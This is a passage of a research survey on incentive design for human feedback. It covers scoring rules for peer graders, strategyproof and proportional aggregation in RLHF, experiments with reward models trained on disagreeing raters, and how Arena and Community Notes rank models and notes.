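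In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for rules that maximise the gain from effort while keeping scores within fixed limits. For a single grade, the best rule makes the expected score V-shaped, with its lowest point when the grader believes the work is exactly average. One such rule gives a score of 0.5 for a report of 0.8. For a higher report, it adds 0.625 times the amount by which the true grade exceeds 0.8, and for a lower report, it adds 0.625 times the amount by which the true grade falls short of 0.8. If half of the submissions deserve 0.6 and half deserve 1, a lazy grader scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one 0.625, so effort raises the score by 12.5 points instead of four.

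Averaging separate scores for each element of a rubric can weaken the incentive again. Li and colleagues show that scoring graders on only one element, which they choose after reading, can work much better. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to people who choose how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Written feedback is harder to score, but *ElicitationGPT* (2024) used language models to score it. These scores agreed with an instructor's assessment of the reviews better than scores based on numerical grades did.

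### When nobody can check the answer

An instructor can't check whether a rater truly prefers B to C. The simplest alternative is to compare raters with each other, but this can reward collusion. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students whose marks for grading depended on agreement with the consensus. Students began giving every submission full marks, which saved time and produced perfect agreement. By the thirteenth assignment, 60% of students were doing this, and diligent graders were losing marks for disagreeing with them.

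As a remedy, de Alfaro and colleagues arrange students in a tree with the instructor at the top. Each student grades one submission that the person above them also grades, and is scored on how closely the two grades match. Accurate grading is then an equilibrium, and the instructor has to grade only a few submissions, however large the class. They report that the share of students who gave only top marks fell to less than half once they used incentives based on an instructor's grades. This comparison was made over time without a control group, and some of the remaining top marks were probably deserved.

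Peer prediction methods are meant to reward honesty without an instructor. Stanford describes a version by Kong and Schoenebeck that pays raters according to mutual information, which measures how much one rater's answers help predict another's. Suppose two raters each choose the first response half the time and agree on 80% of comparisons. Their answers share about 0.28 bits of information per comparison. If both always choose the first response, they agree every time but share zero bits, because neither answer is informative. In the model, honesty is the best strategy, and it pays more than any other joint strategy except consistently relabelling the answers.

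The model assumes that raters can use only their private opinions. Two annotators could instead agree to always choose the longer response. If the longer response comes first half the time, their answers share a full bit of information, so they earn more than honest raters. De Alfaro and colleagues assume that raters won't use this kind of strategy, because they think students would object to a scheme that arbitrarily gave some of them low grades. That reason doesn't apply to annotators, who have no stake in which response wins.

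### Strategic raters in language-model training

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies individual raters. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospital departments, that jointly pay to fine-tune one model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sets aside estimating preferences and examines how to combine them. The table shows their assumptions.

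| Work | What participants want | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | A model that does well on their own weighted sum of features | Answers to a fixed set of comparisons |
| Sun and colleagues | A high average reward from the model, minus what they pay | A reward model and the size of their group |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Choices that do well on their own weighted sum of features | Their feature weights |

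In all three, a strategyproof method must make honesty best whatever the others report, so participants don't need to know anything about each other.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example of a rater who gains by lying. One rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. The first response has half a unit of each, and the second has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. A developer who maximises total welfare picks the first response, which is worth 0.5 to each rater. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the second response wins, which raises the liar's utility to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's to zero. The researchers also prove that, in the worst case, a single rater who exaggerates about a feature that nobody cares about can destroy almost all the welfare that one existing method would achieve.

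Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, any method that completely rules out such lies (a strategyproof method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. With a hundred raters, this bound is 1%. A method that always follows one rater does badly when the others want the opposite, and a method that chooses between two fixed options does badly when both are nearly worthless.

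They therefore propose a method that leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates feature weights and their uncertainty separately for each rater. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters and picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), times a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible models. Four times as many comparisons per rater would halve this bound.

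The proof assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently. If the estimates are exact, a majority vote then decides whether to have more or less of each feature, so exaggerating doesn't help. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the welfare loss shrinks as raters and comparisons are added, provided that the median weight is close to the average. This condition can fail, and the loss may then persist because the method, like any majority vote, ignores how strongly people feel. Their main text contains no experiment.

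Sun and colleagues use payments instead. They prove that without payments, a group that values every response above zero, but some more than others, can gain by lying, no matter what the other groups report. It understates the value of its least favourite response, and training then makes that response rarer. Sun and colleagues extend the VCG mechanism to include the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and prove that groups then do best by reporting both their preferences and their size honestly. If errors in measuring rewards are at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

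Calculating the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group. The developer can reuse models saved during the main run, but this weakens the guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early preserves honesty, but the developer may have to pay some groups.

Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. Without payments, a group could benefit by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With payments, honesty was best in every case. The tests show that simple lies can affect a real language model, but not whether people would tell them, because the groups were reward models.

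Wojtowicz and colleagues show that other strategyproof rules are possible when preferences are weighted sums of features. A developer can hold a separate vote on each pair of responses the system must choose between, counting only which response each person's weights favour. This is strategyproof as long as extra support never hurts a response, because exaggerating a preference has no effect. Random dictatorship is a special case, and they prove that a single model can reproduce or closely approximate its average effect on everyone.

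Random dictatorship has no worst-case welfare guarantee in the setting Wojtowicz and colleagues study. If ninety people each gain 1 from an option and ten each lose 10, rejecting it is better overall, but a randomly chosen dictator would accept it 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such extreme pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare on these datasets. They assumed the recorded choices were honest, so this result measures the welfare lost by preventing lies, not how often people lie.

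They prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if raters never make mistakes and the system meets the same comparisons in use as in training, which seems to contradict the example at the start of this section. But their system picks each of two offered responses with its fitted probability. A's average win rate is 60% whether or not the sixty lie, so the lie only replaces some of B's wins with wins for C, which the sixty like less than B. Lying benefits them when the developer then trains a language model to favour the response with the highest score.

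### Motive and means

All three papers assume that participants care about the finished model and would lie to change it, but none documents a real person doing so. How plausible that assumption is depends on who the raters are.

Paid annotators can have considerable influence on a model. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, so on average each supplied around 2.5% of the judgments. But they may never use the model, and they probably care more about finishing quickly and keeping their jobs than about how it behaves. The students who gave everyone full marks are better evidence of this kind of behaviour than of attempts to steer a model.

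Quality checks can also create a motive to lie. Stanford notes that agreement between annotators is often a more practical check than peer prediction. Suppose a developer pays a bonus whenever two raters agree. A rater among the forty who prefer B to A would match a random honest colleague about 40% of the time by telling the truth and about 60% by choosing A. The developer would then see more agreement than exists. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they work only for facts.

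Users have a stronger interest in the result because they use the model. But a single user among millions has almost no effect on a shared model, and may not know how the developer uses a thumbs-up. If the developer personalises the model, a user has more influence over it but usually little reason to lie.

Organised groups are more likely to have both the motive and the means to misreport preferences. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its products, or a campaign might want it to repeat a political claim, and either could coordinate ratings from many accounts. Public chatbot leaderboards are also an obvious target. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention raters who promote their own narratives as a reason for their research, but don't document a case.

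Strategyproofness offers limited protection against such groups, because it covers only one participant acting alone. When each comparison is voted on separately, two groups that care about different topics can both gain by trading votes. Under random dictatorship, someone with a thousand fake accounts has a thousand chances of being drawn. Other researchers assume that some fraction of the comparisons is corrupted and look for training methods that still work. These methods may work better against organised attacks, since the developer doesn't need to know what the attackers want, but the developer still has to estimate how much of the data they control.

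## Experiments with models trained on disagreeing raters

The theorems about RLHF's voting rule assume unlimited comparisons and training that finds the exact optimum. Researchers run experiments to check whether the same effects appear in neural networks trained on limited data. They usually choose a population with known preferences, generate comparisons from it, train models in different ways and measure how the models differ. Most of these experiments use simulated raters, which are either short programs or language models playing a role.

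With simulated raters, the researchers know what every rater wants. If two rules produce different models from the same answers, the difference comes from the rule or from something that changed along with it. But a simulation can't show how often real people disagree, or about what. It also can't test the model of how people choose, because simulated raters follow whichever model the researchers gave them.

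### Early experiments

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell tested distributional preference learning, their method of giving each response a range of possible scores, described for example by a mean and a variance. The chance that one response beats another is the chance that a score drawn at random from the first response's range is higher than one drawn from the second's. In the medicine example, sixty raters put the bare answer (A) first and forty put it last, so it should get a wide range.

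In their first test, which was artificial, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility was twice the number for half the raters and zero for the rest. Option 0.9 therefore had a higher average utility than option 0.7 (0.9 against 0.7), but it beat a random option only 50% of the time, while option 0.7 won 80% of the time. Standard reward learning followed the win rates, as the Borda theorem predicts. The distributional model correctly gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8.

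The second test used real raters. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all the data isn't given the criterion used for each comparison. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

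| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is near the bottom of a response's range, at a value the model expects the response to exceed 99% of the time. The improvement came from this pessimism, because the distributional model did worse than the standard one when it used average scores. The ranges also showed that the criteria conflicted. In this version of the method, differences between responses explained 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two combined.

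The raters were real, but they disagreed because they were given two different sets of instructions, not because their values conflicted. The researchers also tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. Pessimism seems reasonable when the dispute is about harm. But if people have different tastes, it would penalise any response that a small minority strongly dislikes, however many others want it.

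*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and co-authors, 2024) proposed training a language model for the worst-off group of raters. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best explains their answers, refits each reward model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The developer then trains the language model in steps, each time using the reward model of the group that the language model currently serves worst.

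In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for film reviews with a positive tone and 20% were for short reviews. A model trained on the pooled comparisons wrote positive reviews but didn't keep them short, while the MaxMin model wrote short, positive reviews. These two aims are easy to reconcile, though, since a review can be both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different tastes. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups and fitted a single reward model for each ratio. The last column below shows the overall accuracy, recalculated with each group weighted by its size.

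| Ratio of groups | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group | Published total | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 61% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 59% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 57% | 69% |

When one group of raters outnumbered the other ten to one, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices worse than a coin flip would. The published totals give both groups equal weight, so they fall as the split becomes more uneven. Weighted by group size, accuracy is the same at ten to one as at one to one, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the model's poor accuracy on the smaller group.

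The trained language models showed a similar pattern. For one pair of groups, GPT-4 chose the MaxMin model's responses over the starting model's 58% of the time when judging for the first group and 56% when judging for the second. For a model trained with a single reward on ten-to-one data, the figures were 56% and 45%. This evidence is weak because the test had only 50 prompts and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the responses. The researchers also set the number of groups to the correct value, two, which a developer with real raters wouldn't know. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin training as computationally demanding and sometimes unstable, and proposes an alternative that needs less computation.

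*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) tested Nash learning, which trains a language model to write responses that people prefer to those of a competing model. The models were trained to summarise text, and PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compared the summaries. A model trained only against itself beat the RLHF model 49% of the time. The best model was trained against a mixture of itself and the starting model, with a weight of one eighth on the starting model, and beat the RLHF model 60% of the time. A model trained only against the starting model beat the RLHF model 15% of the time.

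The choice of opponent therefore mattered much more than the choice between Nash learning and RLHF. Munos and co-authors said they weren't trying to show that either method was superior. The two methods rely on different learned preference models, which may differ in quality, and the researchers hadn't tuned each method's settings. They also didn't vary how much raters disagreed, so the experiment shows that Nash learning can work on a practical task, but not whether it handles disagreement better than RLHF.

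### Changing the voting rule

The experiments in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* come closer to isolating the rule. Their main population has the same preferences as the medicine example, with colours in place of responses. Three fifths of the simulated raters rank blue, red, green from best to worst, and the other two fifths rank red, green, blue. Blue is the majority's favourite, like the bare answer in the medicine example, but red wins on Borda's points by 7 to 6.

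The researchers prompted copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite among the three colours. They generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one rater. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another by self-play, which should approximate a maximal lottery. The RLHF model almost always answered red and the self-play model almost always answered blue.

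They then removed green from the options. Both models now answered blue, so including green, which nobody ranks first, had reversed the RLHF model's answer. In a third test, equal groups of raters had preferences that formed a cycle. The self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green. The true Borda scores are equal here, but with 2,048 comparisons the measured win rates would typically differ by a percentage point or two by chance. Strong training towards the highest score can turn that small difference into a model that gives the same colour almost every time.

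RLHF and self-play use different training algorithms as well as different rules, so the contrast between red and blue has two possible causes. The test without green is cleaner because it kept the RLHF algorithm and changed only the options. The main weakness is that the researchers used a single question with three one-word answers. The model could learn a separate preference for each answer, as the Borda theorem assumes, and never had to generalise to a response that nobody had rated. A real developer would also use a stronger drift penalty, which would make the results less extreme.

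### Giving each group its share

Without a drift penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning can give no probability to the option that a 49% minority prefers. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that gives each option a probability close to the share of raters who like it best.

Random dictatorship does this exactly, but a developer can't calculate those shares from pairwise comparisons. If half the raters rank three options X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X, every pair splits 50–50. The splits would be the same if half ranked them Y, X, Z and half ranked them Z, X, Y. But Y is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second.

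Comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of raters who favour each option. Raters whose favourite is Y choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed Y's lowest win rate against any other option. Kim and colleagues make each option's probability proportional to this limit. In the medicine example, the lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, so the rule gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the share of raters who favour each.

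A developer can also move the rule towards the majority. If u is an option's lowest win rate, the option's probability becomes proportional to u × exp(s·u), where s (β in Kim and colleagues' notation) sets how strongly the rule favours the leading options. With s at 10, A's probability in the medicine example rises from 60% to 92%. As s grows without limit, the rule approaches the maximin rule, which always picks the option whose lowest win rate is highest.

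To test this, Kim and colleagues used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. They drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings and gave the same kind of data to each rule, repeating this 50 times. They used no language model, so only the rule changed.

They measured how often the chosen film beats a film picked at random. RLHF scored 78%, Nash learning 77% and the proportional rule 60%. They also measured proportionality by dividing each film's probability by the share of people who ranked it first and taking the lowest result. The proportional rule scored 0.49, so every film got at least about half its share. RLHF and Nash learning scored zero. Raising s gradually moved the new rule's result to RLHF's.

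Each rule did best on the measure that matches its design. A film's win rate against a random film is its Borda score, so RLHF was almost certain to come first on that measure. A rule must score zero on proportionality if even one film that somebody ranked first is never picked. The experiment is therefore most useful for showing that the trade-off is large on real preferences. Proportionality counts only first-place rankings, so a rule gets no credit for choosing a film that nearly everyone ranks second.

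Kim and colleagues also took real film rankings and simulated groups misreporting them to help their favourite film. On average, the misreporting raised that film's probability by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new rule with s set to 1.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared the result with DPO. In one task, 1,000 simulated raters had preferences about ten colours. In the other two, GPT-4.1 simulated groups of raters who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles, using a dataset of 52,000 prompts. The win rates below are measured against the starting model.

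| Task | Proportional rule: win rate | Proportional rule: proportionality | DPO: win rate | DPO: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

The colour task shows the same trade-off as the films, but even the proportional rule gave some colour less than a tenth of its share. Part of the reason is that pairwise comparisons contain too little information. Kim and colleagues prove that with ten options, no method based on them can guarantee proportionality above 0.2 for every population. The differences on the other two tasks are much smaller. Kim and colleagues attribute this largely to errors by GPT-4.1, which also had to decide which group each response suited. The choice of rule could also matter less for ordinary prompts than for a list of colours, and this experiment can't separate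 the two explanations.

### Several reward models instead of one

Another option is to keep the disagreement until after reward learning. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) fits a small set of weighted reward models and treats each one as a voter. The set is calibrated if the weighted vote on every pair of responses matches the split among the raters. Two reward models are enough for the medicine example, one with weight 60% that ranks the responses A, B, C and one with weight 40% that ranks them B, C, A.

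Unlike MaxMin training, this method doesn't require the developer to know which rater gave which answer. It needs several raters per comparison, and the developer must record the size of each majority, not just the winner. The first reward model learns to predict how the raters split on each comparison. Each further model learns from the remaining errors, and the developer then readjusts all the weights.

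Halpern and colleagues built sets of eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on each of four datasets. Three contain judgments from real people, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 raters per comparison. In the fourth, ten automated scores replace the raters. The researchers compared each set with the best result that a single reward model could achieve if it always voted for one response or the other. If raters split 75 to 25, for example, such a model's vote is off by at least 25 percentage points. On prompts not used in training, two to four reward models were enough to match the splits better than this limit on all four datasets. Using more than about six brought little further benefit.

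The limit is hard to beat in one way, because the imaginary single model is given the majority's vote on every test question. But the limit counts only which score is higher, so it excludes the obvious competitor, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model that predicts a probability, such as 75%, directly from the gap between two scores. The result shows that several rankings can represent a divided population better than one ranking can, but not that several reward models predict the size of a split better than one model that outputs probabilities.

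Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the reward models in each set had different preferences. They generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and had every reward model rank them. The rankings differed clearly, and were most alike for the smallest dataset, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The differences could reflect different values, but two poorly trained reward models would also rank responses differently.

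The next step would be to train a separate language model on each reward model. A service could then show users several responses, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues didn't train these language models. They used each reward model's highest-ranked responses as a stand-in, so it is unclear whether the trained language models would differ in the same way.

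Reward models can also be calibrated on pairs and still be wrong about how many raters rank each response first. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, two reward models could match every 50–50 split while one of them ranked Y first, even if Y was nobody's favourite. A service that picked one of the resulting language models at random would then often give a response that no rater wanted most. Avoiding this would require asking raters for rankings or for the best of several responses.

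### Do people choose as the models assume?

Most of the simulated raters above have a fixed ranking and report it consistently. Psychologists have tested whether people do the same. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky asked students to choose between gambles that differed by small steps. The gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step raising the chance by 1 in 24 and cutting the prize by 25 cents. Tversky showed the chances as slices of a circle, which made neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart.

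Some students usually chose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent but the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart, so each of these students' choices formed a cycle. A model that gives each option a single score cannot represent this, and neither can a mixture of such models if each person belongs to one type. Raters' choices could form a similar cycle across a series of responses in which each is slightly better written and slightly less accurate than the one before.

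The experiment shows that such cycles are possible but not that they are common. Tversky designed the gambles to produce them and selected eight students who had shown signs of the pattern in an earlier session. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that most of the apparent violations weren't statistically significant.

Another experiment examined what people compare when they judge behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, they assumed that a rater prefers the video clip with the higher total reward. In a hypothetical driving game, every move loses one point and reaching the destination earns fifty. A clip of a car driving towards its destination and a clip of one driving away both lose one point per move, so this assumption predicts an even split, but most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

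Knox and co-authors (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They taught crowdworkers how a simple driving game was scored and asked them to compare clips. Their model predicted the crowdworkers' choices better than a model based on total reward did, and the reward functions they learned with it led to better driving. The researchers could calculate the best possible behaviour because they had written the game's scoring. Chatbot responses have no such score, so it is harder to test what raters are comparing.

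## Observations of deployed rating systems

Millions of people rate chatbot responses and fact-checking notes on public platforms. Their ratings can show what a theorem or simulation can't, such as what sways real raters and what companies do when a high score is worth money. The causes of the results are harder to identify because operators often change several things at once, raters choose what to rate, and outsiders see only part of the data.

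### How Arena scores language models

Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Arena is now a company, and in 2026 it reported over 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes.

The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, which gives each language model one score. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). The operators then rescale the scores to resemble Elo ratings and shift them so a reference model has a fixed score.

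Some models appear in more comparisons, or "battles", than others. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models can appear more often, and Arena reweights the votes to compensate when it fits the scores. Arena says this keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Reweighting can correct for how often two models are compared, but not for who votes or what they ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

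### What style control corrects

In August 2024 the site's operators asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when they adjusted for response length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text).

Suppose models X and Y are equally good, but raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If X writes the longer response in 80% of its battles with Y, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of them, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ranks X above Y. Style control adds the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a coefficient estimated from the votes. Because X wins 60% of battles when its response is longer and 40% when it is shorter, the best fit attributes X's whole advantage to length and gives both models the same score. If X's responses were always longer, battles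 between X and Y couldn't separate length from quality, and the operators would have to estimate the effect of length from other models' battles.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made a similar adjustment to AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark. The adjusted results agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, and developers could gain less by making their models wordier.

Style can matter more to raters than accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved language models' ratings but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

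Arena's team later added emojis and positive tone to the list of style features, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. But Arena cautions that this analysis is observational, and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Length can also go along with better answers. In the medicine example, the warning makes answer B longer than the bare answer A. If raters prefer B because of the warning, style control may attribute part of their preference to length. The adjusted score estimates how models would compare if their responses had the same style, which isn't the same as how good their responses are.

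The effect of style on votes also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so they used an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit by default for the search leaderboard.

Correcting for features that can't be part of a response's quality is easier to justify. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Raters in these battles favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing ranking, run by Scale AI, that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

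### Private tests and unequal exposure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million battles involving 243 models. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Academic laboratories tested none in that period.

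Each score contains random error, so choosing the best of several inflates the result even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If these margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. At that precision, a company that tested 27 identical copies and published only the best score would overstate the model's true score by about 22 points on average.

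Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink as new votes came in. That estimate is compatible with the 22 points above, because scores based on more votes contain less error. Arena also said, correctly, that the two copies' scores were within normal statistical error, but a company can benefit from selection because of that error.

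New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of finding the version that Arena's raters like best. Arena considers this a service because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address companies' ability to choose which scores to publish, which he thinks encourages them to game the system.

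The second complaint was that some companies' models appeared in far more battles than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. More battles give a company more of the public's prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

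The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models, mainly because they defined "open" differently. Arena criticised a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share of open models was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight-only models, a total of 38.6%.

To test whether Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of the data. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. Its score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model judged the ArenaHard responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change. The results do suggest that a company can improve a model on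 Arena's kind of prompt without improving it more generally.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena's business depends on the leaderboard's reputation.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began labelling the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. It also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly withdrawn 205 models while listing only 47 as retired. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the versions, although Singh and colleagues wanted every score published.

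### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The table shows some of their results.

| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
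| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. In those votes, one of the two versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry fit. If a model has a 95% chance of beating an opponent, it needs 19 wins to make up for one loss.

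This shows that the two leaders were almost tied, which is unsurprising for two versions of the same model. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect, so the result doesn't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary. The basketball result shows that close races at the top also occur outside chatbot rankings. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because it used expert raters and 80 carefully written questions. It also had only six models, so the leaders may have been further apart.

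Someone manipulating the ranking can choose which votes to cast, so the most damaging votes matter more in that case. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and co-authors showing that a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This should catch careless and automated voting, but it could also exclude honest people with unusual tastes.

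### Arena in late 2026

By October 2026 Arena ran separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images and video. Its text leaderboard had recently added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In July, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which supplement human votes by ranking language models with reward models based on users' preferences. This is quicker than waiting for people to vote, but a reward model can learn raters' taste for style along with their other preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to introduce a significant bias towards particular formats.

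Another leaderboard, Agent Arena, ranks models that carry out tasks. It bases the ranking on user actions, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. These signals can mislead too. Until September, Arena's "steerability" score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena now counts every turn that it can judge.

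### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

In Community Notes, the social network X's system for adding context to misleading posts, contributors write notes and rate each other's. As *Community Notes by X* explains, a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X then fits a model in which rater u's rating of note n is approximately

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

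Here μ is an overall baseline and i_u measures how generous the rater is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. i_n measures the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. Under the standard rule, a note appears on the post if i_n reaches 0.40 and loses that status if i_n falls below 0.39.

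The fit estimates raters' viewpoints from which notes they rate alike, without anyone labelling the raters as left-wing or right-wing. As a simple example, suppose the fitted f_u is 1 for left-wing raters and −1 for right-wing raters.

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | All supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
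| Note Q | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 45 of 60 |

Let μ be 0.3 and suppose all raters are equally generous, so that i_u is zero. P's average rating is 0.95 on the left and 0.10 on the right. The fit therefore needs 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.95 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0.10, which gives i_n = 0.225 and f_n = 0.425. For Q the averages are 0.80 and 0.70, so i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0.05. X would show Q but not P, even though P has more supporters and a higher overall approval rate. (The real fit also penalises large values, which this calculation ignores.)

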